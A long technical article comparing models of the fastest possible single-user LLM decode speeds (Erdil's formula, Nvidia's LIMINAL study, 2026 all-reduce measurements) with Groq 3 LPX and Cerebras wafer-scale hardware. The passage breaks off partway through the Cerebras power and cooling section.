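N = ((p × W ÷ B) ÷ (L × r × h))^(2/3).

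For Llama 3 70B, one GPU would need 42.4 milliseconds to read the weights, and L × r × h is 0.32 milliseconds. The ratio is about 133, and raising it to the power of two-thirds gives 26 GPUs. The time per token at that size is

3 × (L × r × h)^(2/3) × (p × W ÷ B)^(1/3) − 2 × L × r × h,

or about 4.3 milliseconds. Erdil's table gives 234 tokens per second. The same formula, worked out for other group sizes, shows how the trade-off develops.

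| H100s | Reading weights (ms) | Synchronisation (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 219 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | about 234 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 194 |
| 128 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 144 |

Sixteen GPUs reach 93% of the maximum speed, and the last ten add only the remaining 7%. A group of 128 is slower than a group of eight.

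The smaller Llama 3 8B peaks at 966 tokens per second on 11 GPUs. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, so Erdil used an unofficial description from 2023 and got 56 tokens per second on 173 GPUs. All these figures are for short prompts, where the KV cache is small enough to ignore.

### Why bigger models slow down by the square root

In the formula for the minimum time, the reading time appears under a cube root, so doubling memory bandwidth or halving the number of bits per weight raises the maximum speed by only about 26%. The synchronisation delay is raised to the power of two-thirds, so halving it raises the maximum speed by about 59%. By this formula, a chip designer who wants fast answers to short prompts should work on communication before memory.

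The number of layers also matters more than their width, because every extra layer adds all-reduces. Dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) tend to get both deeper and wider as they grow, with the number of layers rising roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. The formula then gives a time per token proportional to the square root of the model's size, so a model with four times the weights runs at half the speed.

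Erdil checked this rule against speeds that Google researchers published in 2022 for three sizes of their PaLM model. The best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest model, the square-root rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. He also applied the rule to the fastest 2024 speed of Llama 3 8B on Nvidia hardware, about 400 tokens per second. This gives 135 tokens per second for a 70B model and 56 for a 405B model. The fastest Nvidia-based service for Llama 3 70B ran at about 150 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that times commercial AI services.

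The cube-root rule for bandwidth was also fairly accurate. Groq's chips read their on-chip memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. The cube root of 24 is 2.9, and Erdil found that the fastest Groq services were generally two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia ones.

The predicted maximum speeds match the measurements less closely than the scaling rules do. The 70B model was measured at 150 tokens per second, which is 64% of its predicted maximum, and the 8B model at 400, which is 41%. Services also have a reason to run below the maximum, because slower service is cheaper. Erdil's fuller version of the speed model shows that some of the agreement for the 70B model is luck.

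That version includes costs that the simple formula leaves out. Launching each computation on a GPU takes about 4 microseconds. Each all-reduce has a fixed cost of 6.8 microseconds, plus 1.2 microseconds for every additional GPU in the same machine and 10 microseconds for every doubling of the number of machines. Memory runs at 75% of its rated bandwidth. With these costs, Llama 3 70B at 8 bits peaks at 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, even though the weights are half the size. The fuller model matches the leading provider's speed and price only if the provider used speculative decoding. So the simple formula underestimates communication time, and the real services probably used speedups that it does not include.

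In the fuller model, each new GPU generation raised this limit only a little. For the same 8-bit model, the maximum was 105 tokens per second on V100s, 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s. From the V100 to the H100, memory bandwidth rose 3.7-fold, but the maximum speed rose only 45%. The number of GPUs that gave the maximum speed changed more, falling from 102 to 24.

While GPUs wait for an all-reduce, they could be loading the next layer's weights into their caches. Erdil treats this effect as minor, but it could matter in large groups. A layer of a 70B model is 1.75 GB at 16 bits, so 35 GPUs with 50 MB of cache each could hold it. Beyond that size, most of the waiting could overlap with reading the weights, and the true maximum would be somewhat higher than the formula gives.

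### LIMINAL, Nvidia's limit study

Four Nvidia researchers asked a similar question about chips, some of which do not exist yet, using a performance model called LIMINAL. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) covered three language models. The later version, *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), compares the performance model's predictions with measurements on existing hardware and reports a mean absolute error of 7.6%. *Serving Intelligence*, a later set of slides by Sankaralingam, one of the four, gives a wider set of speeds for eight language models.

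The newer figures are much higher for mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 went from 52 tokens per second to 522 on eight chips, and from about 660 to 2,400 on 128 chips. The old eight-chip figure matches the speed of reading nearly all of the model's 694 billion weights for each token, and the new one matches reading only the 61 billion that a token uses. Llama 3 70B uses all its weights for each token, and its figure of 2,100 tokens per second on 128 chips did not change.

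The basic formula is

time per token = the longer of (arithmetic time, reading time) + synchronisation delay.

The reading time is the combined size of the weights and the KV cache, divided by the total bandwidth of all the chips. The synchronisation delay is the time for one all-reduce, multiplied by three all-reduces per layer and by the number of layers. Any pipeline stages add 0.1 microseconds each. Davies and colleagues set the time for one all-reduce at 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and at a constant 1.5 microseconds in groups of 16 to 128 chips, the largest they allow for one layer. They took these values from fast experimental and specialised chips.

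The first version applied the formula to five designs. The last column gives the number of chips needed just to hold Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, calculated by simple division.

| Design | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Memory per chip | Chips to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3e, modelled on Blackwell | 4 | 96 GB | 1 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 1 |
| DRAM stacked in three dimensions | 30 | 36 GB | 2 |
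| SRAM on the chip | 117 | 512 MB | 137 |
| Wafer-scale SRAM | 2,250 | 11 GB | 7 |

Here a chip means one large piece of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two of them, with a combined memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, so 128 chips correspond to 64 Blackwell GPUs. The HBM4 design has more memory bandwidth per chip than Nvidia's Rubin, which gets 22 TB/s for two chips.

When Llama 3 70B runs on 128 HBM3e chips, synchronisation takes nearly three-quarters of the time. At 8 bits, the chips read the weights in 0.14 milliseconds, and the 240 all-reduces that synchronise them take 0.36 milliseconds. The total is 0.50 milliseconds per token, or about 2,000 tokens per second, close to the published 2,100. Switching to HBM4 memory, which is 4.5 times as fast, would raise the speed only to about 2,600, and even infinitely fast memory would leave it under 2,800.

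Larger dense models gain more from faster memory because they spend a larger share of their time reading from it. In the first version of the paper, Llama 3 405B with a context of 128,000 tokens levels off near 750 tokens per second with HBM3e and reaches 1,500 to 2,800 with the faster memory types. Davies and colleagues still favour DRAM designs, because SRAM designs are much less efficient per dollar and per watt.

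At 10,000 tokens per second, each token can take only 100 microseconds. Llama 3 70B needs 240 all-reduces per token, so each one would have to finish in 0.42 microseconds even if nothing else took any time. The wafer-scale design in the study, with its very fast connections, still takes 0.8 microseconds for each. Davies and colleagues therefore conclude that substantial gains beyond 10,000 tokens per second require algorithmic advances as well as better chips. They have in mind smaller models, shorter contexts, and ways of producing more than one token per pass. Sankaralingam extends the argument to 50,000 and 100,000 tokens per second.

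Changing the model's architecture could also help. Erdil describes running attention and the feed-forward block in parallel on the same input instead of one after the other, as Google's PaLM did. This can cut the four successive all-reduces he counts per layer to two.

Raptor, a commercial AI accelerator from d-Matrix, resembles one of the study's hypothetical designs. Each card has 32 GB of stacked DRAM, according to HotHardware. D-Matrix claims around 1,000 tokens per second per user on a model in the "3T class", which presumably means about three trillion weights. The company has published little else about the product's performance.

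### Where the ninefold gap comes from

Erdil and the Nvidia researchers also differ on assumptions other than synchronisation. Erdil assumes an H100 with 3.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 16-bit weights and four all-reduces per layer, while the Nvidia researchers assume a chip with 4 TB/s, 8-bit weights and three all-reduces. We can see how much each difference contributes by starting from Erdil's formula, changing one assumption at a time and re-optimising the group size after each change.

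| Assumption changed | Tokens per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| None (Erdil's formula) | about 234 | 26 |
| 8 bits per weight instead of 16 | 308 | 16 |
| 4 TB/s of bandwidth instead of 3.3 | 333 | 14 |
| Three all-reduces per layer instead of four | 396 | 17 |
| 1.5 microseconds per all-reduce, whatever the group size | about 2,000 | 128 |

Precision, bandwidth and the number of all-reduces together account for a factor of 1.7. The fixed delay accounts for a factor of five, and making the changes in the opposite order gives about the same result. In Erdil's ring, an all-reduce among 128 GPUs takes about 21 microseconds, 14 times as long as Davies and colleagues assume. Because their delay is fixed, adding chips never slows the model down, so their fastest group is the largest one they allow.

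### What an all-reduce costs in 2026

Measurements from 2026 support parts of both assumptions. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Nvidia and ETH Zürich, explains that the number of rounds in an all-reduce depends on the method. The number grows in proportion to the number of GPUs in a ring, and with its logarithm in a tree, where pairs combine their results and then pairs of pairs do the same. When every GPU can reach every other one directly through switches, one or two rounds can be enough for a group of any size, and most communication software now offers such methods. Erdil's growing delay therefore no longer has to apply within a group of GPUs that share Nvidia's fast NVLink connections.

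The delay is longer than Davies and colleagues assume. On four Nvidia GB200 GPUs, a small all-reduce took 11.0 microseconds with the ring method in Nvidia's standard communication software. Erdil's fuller model gives 10.4 for four GPUs in one machine, so it describes ordinary software well. Shen and colleagues cut the time to 2.37 microseconds with new software, which they report comes within 7% of the hardware limit. If that holds for this test, the limit for four GPUs is about 2.2 microseconds, well above the 0.2 that LIMINAL uses for small groups and also above the 1.5 it uses for 128 chips.

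Much of the time saved came from removing barriers. A barrier is a point where every GPU signals that it is ready and waits for the same signal from all the others. Each barrier takes more than a microsecond, and conventional methods often need two. Shen and colleagues send a small flag in the same indivisible message as the data, so the flag shows that the data has arrived. Alternatively, the receiving GPU fills its memory with a value that should never occur in results and waits for that value to change. For Llama 3.1 70B on the four GPUs, the faster all-reduce shortened the time per token by 8.7%.

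Taneja and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Nvidia, targeted the same barriers with a different method. Each GPU fetches the others' partial results without first checking that they are ready. It also adds a marker to the data, and the GPUs repeat the exchange if the sum of the markers shows that a result was missing. Repeating it rarely adds much time, because the GPUs do identical work and stay closely in step after the first all-reduce of each token. To remove the barrier at the end, GPUs alternate between two areas of memory, so that none can overwrite a result while another is still reading it. The method cut all-reduce time by up to 52%.

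Their baseline measurements are a useful test of both 2025 models. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory, using software already tuned for speed. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43, a speedup of 1.9 times. All-reduces took 30% of the time on eight GPUs. Each token required 64 of them, so each took about 6.7 microseconds, more than 30 times the 0.2 that LIMINAL uses for a group of this size. Neal Crago of Nvidia is an author of both studies. The simple version of Erdil's formula gives 3.7 microseconds for eight GPUs, which is too low but much closer.

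Communication was only part of the problem. Without the all-reduces, each token would still have taken 1.0 millisecond, whereas reading would have taken 0.34 milliseconds if it had split perfectly over eight GPUs. Taneja and colleagues list other sources of delay when a model is spread thinly, including delays inside each GPU and memory that runs below its rated bandwidth. Davies and colleagues deliberately leave these out because they were looking for a limit. They assume that weights always arrive from memory just in time and that software adds no delay.

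Larger models lose a smaller share of their time to all-reduces. Removing them made Llama 3.1 8B 43% faster on eight GPUs, but made Qwen3.5 only 21% faster. Qwen3.5 is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights per token. In an earlier test by Nvidia, all-reduces took about 23% of the decode time for Google's Gemma 2 on eight H100s.

For 2026 hardware, it is therefore better to assume a roughly constant number of rounds, as LIMINAL does, but with a delay of perhaps 2.4 to 7 microseconds. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, the LIMINAL formula then gives about 1,400 tokens per second at 2.4 microseconds and 570 at 7. Both speeds are optimistic because they assume that the delay measured with four and eight GPUs stays the same with 128, which is not guaranteed. Shen and colleagues did not study groups of GPUs that span separate NVLink networks. For those, Erdil's extra 10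 microseconds for each doubling of the number of machines may still be more realistic.

### The predictions beside measured speeds

The best test of both models is a language model that commercial services run at high speed. A chart in a white paper by Tensordyne, a chip company, shows speeds that Artificial Analysis measured in July 2026 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Fireworks reached about 755 tokens per second and Together AI about 575. Groq, which uses its own chips, reached about 490, and most other services stayed below 400.

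Erdil gives no figure for this model, a mixture of experts with about 5 billion active weights. Scaling his maximum for Llama 3 8B by the square-root rule gives roughly 1,200 tokens per second, but this is a loose estimate because he derived the rule for dense models.

| Model | Erdil's formula (H100s) | LIMINAL (HBM3e chips) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 966 on 11 | – | 699 on eight H200s (Taneja and colleagues, 2026; Llama 3.1 version) |
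| Llama 3 70B | 234 on 26 | 381 on 8; 2,100 on 128 | about 150 (fastest Nvidia-based service, 2024) |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 1,200 (scaled from the 8B figure) | 3,200 on 8; 5,000 on 128 | about 755 (fastest of these services, July 2026) |

Erdil's formula is too high by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 in every row, and LIMINAL is too high by a factor of four to seven for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIMINAL, which gives the speed for one user who has the whole machine, while commercial services share their machines among many users. Davies and colleagues report a 7.6% error for existing hardware, which cannot confirm their figures for large groups of GPUs, because those figures assume a shorter delay than Nvidia's current GPUs achieve. A chart in Sankaralingam's slides marks today's delay and a feasible one as separate points.

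Sharing a machine among many users explains part of the gap. On eight H200s, Taneja and colleagues found that the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold between one user and a batch of 256. If Fireworks had been running batches that large, the same machine might have given a single user around 2,600 tokens per second, still about half of LIMINAL's figure for 128 chips. For services that use speculative decoding, the gap is larger than the measurements suggest, because they get several tokens from one pass, which neither the simple formula nor LIMINAL counts.

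## Groq's chips, which keep the model in on-chip memory

When a group of GPUs writes text for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights from HBM and waiting for partial results from other chips. Groq, founded by the former Google TPU engineer Jonathan Ross, designed the language processing unit (LPU) to reduce both delays. Each LPU keeps its share of the model in on-chip SRAM and follows a schedule that software works out before the model runs. Nvidia took over the technology in December 2025 and now sells it in racks of 256 chips, under the name Groq 3 LPX. In a test in August 2026, such a system wrote about 3,400 tokens per second for one user, more than 600 times as fast as people read. But an LPU holds only 500 MB, so a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them.

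### Weights in SRAM

SRAM typically takes six transistors to store one bit, and it sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits. HBM needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, so it fits far more data into the same area, but that data has to pass through connections at the processor's edge. GPUs also have small SRAM caches, which hold data on its way from HBM. An LPU has no HBM and keeps the weights in SRAM.

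Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* gives the memory figures for the current chip, the LP30, and for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. The other rows are calculated by division, assuming 8 bits per model weight.

| | LP30 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory | 3.3 microseconds | 13,000 microseconds |
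| Operations per weight read | about 8 (8-bit) | about 570 (4-bit) |
| Chips to hold 31 billion weights | 62 | 1 |
| Chips to hold a trillion weights | 2,000 | 4 |

The LP30 has only seven times the GPU's bandwidth, but it can read its entire memory about 4,000 times as quickly as the GPU can read its own, because the LP30's memory is much smaller.

The row on operations matters for the choice between speed and throughput because it shows how many users a chip must serve at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. Each user needs two operations per weight, so an LP30 needs a batch of about four users, compared with roughly 300 for a GPU.

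### A schedule for every clock cycle

Fast memory would not help much if the chips still spent microseconds waiting for each other. On a GPU, the time an operation takes depends on whether its data is in a cache and on which other messages are using the same link. This uncertainty is why GPUs need synchronisation barriers. Nvidia divides the time to send a message into the transfer and a "first bit latency", in which the hardware picks a link, synchronises the two ends and resolves conflicts. The messages for one user are small, so this fixed latency makes up most of their time.

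Groq left out the hardware that makes timing unpredictable. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the LP30 has no caches and doesn't predict or reorder instructions. The compiler, the program that translates a model into machine instructions, can therefore calculate when every operation will finish and schedule all 256 chips for every clock cycle. If chip 18 needs a result from chip 17, chip 17 sends it in the cycle when it is ready and chip 18 uses it in the cycle when it arrives, without either chip sending a request or a confirmation.

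According to StorageReview, all data on the chip moves in blocks of 320 numbers, or 320 bytes at 8 bits per number. The compiler can make a chip send the first block of a matrix multiplication's results while it is still computing the rest, which lets much of the communication overlap with the arithmetic.

Each chip has 96 direct links to other chips, each running at 112 gigabits per second, and relays messages between chips that aren't directly connected. Tom's Hardware gives the delay from chip to chip as 350 nanoseconds. The fastest all-reduce that Shen and colleagues measured among four GPUs took 2.37 microseconds, nearly seven times as long. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an all-reduce can need several transfers between chips.

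No two chips' clocks run at exactly the same speed, so the hardware corrects for drift and synchronizes all the chips to one virtual clock, even across racks. The fixed schedule also lets Nvidia predict how much power a chip will draw in each cycle and spread heat evenly. Igor Arsovski, formerly Groq's chief architect and now a vice president at Nvidia, said that spreading heat evenly alone yields 10–11% more performance within the same thermal limit.

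### How many chips a model needs

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has 30.7 billion weights, according to Artificial Analysis, and uses all of them for every token. At 8 bits they take up 30.7 GB, or 62 chips. The simplest layout is a pipeline. It doesn't make a single answer faster, so the ceiling for one user is the bandwidth of one chip divided by the size of the model:

150 TB/s ÷ 30.7 GB ≈ 4,900 tokens per second.

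Passing results along 62 chips at 350 nanoseconds each adds about 21 microseconds to the 205 microseconds that reading takes, which lowers the ceiling to about 4,400 tokens per second. The same division gives about 720 tokens per second for a Rubin GPU and 109 for an H100.

The LPX also uses tensor parallelism. If four chips share each stage of the pipeline, reading the weights takes 51 microseconds instead of 205, and the low delay between chips keeps the extra all-reduces from cancelling the gain. If the whole rack could read the weights at once, it would finish in under a microsecond, and memory bandwidth would hardly limit the speed.

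Memory capacity becomes the problem instead, because a rack's 128 GB has to hold the KV cache as well as the weights. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for one user with 100,000 tokens of context takes about 33 GB at 16 bits, which fills 66 chips. That is more chips than the weights of Gemma 4 31B need.

A model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 chips, or eight racks, to store its weights at 8 bits each. Storing conversations takes additional memory. The current chip doesn't support Nvidia's 4-bit number format, which would halve the number of chips needed for the weights. A later version, the LP35, will support it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026).

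Models of this size are usually mixtures of experts, which are a poor fit for SRAM. DeepSeek-V3 uses less than a tenth of its weights for each token. Storing the rest is cheap in HBM, but an LPU keeps them in SRAM, the most expensive kind of memory. Serving many users at once helps because their tokens pass through different experts, so fewer weights go unused.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

In December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other key staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq stayed an independent company under its former finance chief, Simon Edwards. The announcement gave no price. *GTC 2026激震! 突如現れたGroq 3と消えたRubin CPX* (Ohara, 2026), a Japanese column that treats the deal as an acquisition in practice, attributes the figure of $20 billion to the broadcaster CNBC. *Nvidia begins production of Groq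 AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes the deal as the largest transaction in Nvidia's history.

Because Nvidia did not formally buy Groq, the deal avoided a merger review. In early 2026, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia and the Federal Trade Commission, objecting that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Tom's Hardware found no confirmed investigation of the deal by late August.

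Nvidia presented the Groq 3 chip in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) assumes that Groq had done most of the development before the deal. Samsung manufactures the chip, while TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. To ship it in 2026, Nvidia shelved its own Rubin CPX accelerator, which would have used cheaper GDDR7 memory to read long prompts. Nvidia (2026) announced full production of the LPX on 24 August and named Nebius, a cloud company, as the first to adopt it. Groq still sells access to models running on its chips and plans to install the new racks too.

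### Sharing the work with Rubin GPUs

Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its GPUs. Rubin GPUs have the capacity and the arithmetic for long prompts, and LPUs have the speed for decode. Nvidia's engineers describe three ways to pair an LPX with the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs:

- **Prefill on the GPUs, decode on the LPUs.** The GPUs read the prompt and hand over the KV cache once per turn of the conversation. The LPUs need room for the whole model and the cache.
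- **Attention on the GPUs, feed-forward blocks on the LPUs.** The KV cache stays in the GPUs' HBM, which removes the problem of long conversations. The LPUs still have to hold the feed-forward blocks, and so most of the weights.
- **Speculative decoding.** The draft model runs on the LPUs and the large model on the GPUs. A draft model with eight billion weights at 8 bits fits on 16 chips, and only draft tokens and corrections travel between the racks.

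Splitting each layer puts the most load on the connection between racks, because data has to cross it for every full-attention layer. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre business, wants AI agents to exchange text at 1,500 tokens per second or more. At 1,500, each token can take at most 667 microseconds, so a model with 80 such layers would have about 8 microseconds per layer for the trip to the LPUs and back and all the arithmetic. The GPUs also don't follow a fixed schedule, so a separate programmable chip has to sit between the two systems.

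Speculative decoding avoids the capacity problem almost entirely, but its speed depends on how often the small model guesses correctly.

### The Gemma 4 31B test

Artificial Analysis measured the LPX in August 2026 on Gemma 4 31B. The median speed was practically the same with a prompt of 100,000 tokens (3,431 tokens per second) as with one of 10,000 (3,382). In the earlier GPU example, by contrast, a 128,000-token cache cut the ceiling for Llama 3 70B from 96 tokens per second to 43. Nvidia says that its tests and those of Artificial Analysis found no loss of precision or quality in the output.

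The table lists these results alongside those of other services running the same model. The October figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, which covers 11 public services but not the LPX or Cerebras.

| System | Tokens per second | Prompt (tokens) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 100,000 | Private system, one request at a time, August |
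| Groq 3 LPX | 3,382 | 10,000 | Same |
| Next-fastest service in August | 870 | 100,000 | Public service |
| SambaNova | 488 | 10,000 | Public service, October |
| Modular | 290 | 10,000 | Public service, October |
| FriendliAI | 139 | 10,000 | Public service, October |
| SiliconFlow (slowest) | 8.8 | 10,000 | Public service, October |

Nvidia's claim of a fourfold lead compares the first row with the third. The test conditions considerably favoured the LPX. Nvidia ran the machine in its own data centre before any customer had access, and Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one at a time, so each had the whole system to itself. The public services were also handling other customers. In Taneja and colleagues' test, sharing eight H200s among 256 users slowed each user's output more than 3.5-fold. If the service that ran at 870 tokens per second was sharing its machines that widely, the difference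 in conditions could account for most of the lead.

Sharing chips among users and using older hardware can greatly reduce speed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Groq*, Groq's public service runs Llama 3.1 8B at 645 tokens per second, slightly below the 699 that one user got from those eight H200s. Groq's earlier chips held 230 MB of memory each, less than half as much as the LP30.

Nvidia's own measurements on Gemma 4 31B are higher. On a set of coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers came at 5,520 or more. In a demonstration on stage, the LPX reached 10,996, which Arsovski noted was "self-reported". At that speed each token takes 91 microseconds, less than half of the 205 that a plain pipeline needs just to read the weights. The demonstration must therefore have used tensor parallelism, speculative decoding or both. The variation in speed among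 the coding answers also suggests speculative decoding, since a machine with a fixed schedule should otherwise write them all at similar speeds. Nvidia does not mention speculative decoding in its description of these tests.

All these figures cover only decode, so they leave out the time a user waits for the system to read the prompt. At 3,431 tokens per second, generating 5,000 tokens of reasoning and code takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. The LPX's speed on a very large model has not been demonstrated. Gemma 4 31B fits in one rack, and Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's presentation did not address the speed of trillion-weight models on LPUs alone.

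### What the speed costs

No one has independently measured the LPX's cost per token yet, and the test of one request at a time gives little information about it. A rack that wrote 3,431 tokens per second all day would produce about 296 million tokens. CoreWeave, a cloud company, charges $0.34 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 31B, and at that price a day's tokens would sell for about $100. At $45 per million tokens, Nvidia's target price for trillion-weight models on the LPX and Rubin together, they would sell for about $13,000.

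A real service would do better than this, because the other stages of the pipeline can work on other users' tokens. Even so, the LPX makes commercial sense mainly if customers will pay far more for fast text than for ordinary text. Nvidia expects them to. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding would use Groq chips.

It is hard to tell how much of Nvidia's claimed efficiency gain comes from the LPUs. Nvidia advertises 35 times the throughput per megawatt for Rubin and LPX together over its previous generation, Blackwell, on trillion-weight models. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that Nvidia also claims up to 30 times for Rubin without LPUs on a long coding workload. The workloads differ, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't show what the LPUs add, but much of the 35-fold gain may come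 from Rubin.

The more relevant claim is that adding LPUs makes Rubin three to five times as fast on a two-trillion-weight model with 400,000 tokens of context. Nvidia's engineers label their chart for a model of that size a projection, based on a scaled-up version of gpt-oss-120b, although Tom's Hardware describes the speedup as Nvidia's own measurement.

The LP30 closely resembles the hypothetical SRAM chip in Davies and colleagues' limit study, which favoured DRAM on cost and power. Their comparison leaves out the LPU's growing advantage of needing no HBM, which is scarce and increasingly expensive. Nvidia can therefore build LPUs without taking memory away from its GPUs.

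### Reports of a move to stacked DRAM

In October 2026 several outlets reported that the next LPU will use DRAM stacked in three dimensions. China.com's *消息NVIDIA下代Groq LPU芯片转向3D堆叠DRAM，放弃大SRAM方案* (2026) traces the story to ZDNet Korea and gives two reasons for a change: SRAM holds little data, and newer manufacturing processes barely make it denser, so they would not solve the capacity problem by themselves.

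The reports give little detail. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'nın AI planları büyüyor* attributes the plan to industry sources and gives no launch date. According to the Chinese headline, Nvidia is abandoning large SRAM, but DonanımHaber considers it unclear whether the new chip would combine both kinds of memory or they would go into separate products.

The stacked-DRAM design in Davies and colleagues' study, with 36 GB per chip at 30 TB/s, gives a rough idea of the tradeoff between memory capacity and speed. A trillion-weight model would fit on 28 such chips instead of 2,000 LP30s. Gemma 4 31B would fit on one chip, but it could generate at most about 980 tokens per second there, a fifth of the SRAM pipeline's maximum. Reaching today's speeds would require at least four chips to share every layer, which would need the fast, precisely timed links that Groq developed for SRAM.

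## Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

Cerebras Systems, a Californian company founded in 2015, also keeps models in SRAM, but its processors are much larger than Groq's chips. Each one takes up most of a silicon wafer, is about the size of a dinner plate, and holds 44 GB, almost 90 times as much as an LP30. In May 2026 Cerebras machines ran a trillion-weight model at 981 tokens per second, about 185 times as fast as people read. Later that year Cerebras began to combine them with GPUs, which process the prompt while the wafers generate the answer.

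### Why manufacturers cut wafers into chips

A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine prints circuits onto it one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can cover at most about 860 square millimetres. The manufacturer then saws along the narrow strips left between the rectangles and packages each piece as a separate chip.

Cutting a wafer into chips also limits the damage from defects, such as a speck of dust that ruins a few transistors. Suppose a factory averages one defect per 1,000 square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre chip then has a 45% chance of having no defects. The manufacturer can discard the bad chips, or switch off their faulty sections and sell them as slower models. A processor the size of Cerebras's, at 46,225 square millimetres, would have about 46 defects, so practically no wafer would be perfect.

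Cerebras therefore assumes that every wafer has defects. It divides the processor into 900,000 cores, each about a twentieth of a square millimetre in area, so a defect usually disables only one core. The wafer has spare cores and spare connections, and Cerebras routes traffic around the faulty ones. Losing 46 cores would remove 0.005% of the total. On large GPU chips, each of the same defects would disable a much bigger unit. To join the printed rectangles into one processor, the manufacturer adds wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut.

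### Memory beside every core

The current wafer, the WSE-3, powers the CS-3, a machine Cerebras launched in March 2024. Each core has about 49 KB of SRAM next to its arithmetic circuits and exchanges data with its neighbours over wires on the wafer. Weights have to move between chips only when the model is too big for one wafer.

In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a rack with three faster wafers. The first two rows of the table below give peak rates. In the row for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the CS-4 figure comes from The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, and the CS-3 figure is half of that.

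| | CS-3 (one wafer) | CS-4, per wafer | CS-4 rack (three wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised 16-bit rate, counting skipped zeros | 125 petaflops | 250 | 750 |
| 16-bit rate without skipping | about 12.5 petaflops | 25 | 75 |
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s | 129.6 PB/s |
| Bandwidth between cores | 26.7 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s | 160.5 PB/s |
| Bandwidth off the wafer | 1.2 Tbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s | 7.2 Tbit/s |
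| Delay for data leaving the wafer | 5 microseconds | as low as 2 | as low as 2 |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes. A CS-3 can read its entire memory in 2 microseconds, compared with 3.3 for an LP30 and 13,000 for a Rubin GPU.

The wafer is much less impressive at arithmetic. A CS-4 wafer performs 25 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, not counting skipped zeros. That is about six times as much as a Rubin GPU, but the wafer has almost 30 times the silicon area. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports that Cerebras withheld its arithmetic rates for years because they fell short of leading GPUs per watt and per square millimetre. It also points out that the arithmetic rate matters less for large networks because memory usually limits them. That is true of decode, but prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, and the wafer's weakness at arithmetic is the main reason for adding GPUs.

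### Power and cooling

The CS-2, the machine before the CS-3, used up to 23 kilowatts, according to TechInsights. Cerebras said the WSE-3 draws the same power as the previous chip, so a CS-3 should also need about 23 kilowatts, as much as 33 H100s. This is less power per square millimetre than an H100 uses, but it is difficult to deliver it all to a single piece of silicon and then remove the heat.

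Processors run at around one volt, so 23 kilowatts requires more than 20,000 amperes. Conductors along the wafer's edge could not carry that current to the middle without large losses. *Cerebras Systems*, a timeline compiled automatically by gentic.news, lists three techniques that Cerebras disclosed in June 2026: vertical power delivery, flexible interposers and direct-impingement cooling. Vertical delivery brings the current in through the face of the wafer, so every core is close to a supply. Direct impingement aims jets of coolant at the hot surface instead of letting liquid flow along it.

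An interposer is a layer that connects a chip to the board beneath it. A wafer needs a flexible one because silicon and circuit boards expand at different rates when heated. If both warm by 50 degrees, a typical board grows about 0.13 millimetres more than the silicon across the wafer's width. The mismatch is proportional to width, so it is small enough for small chips to tolerate.

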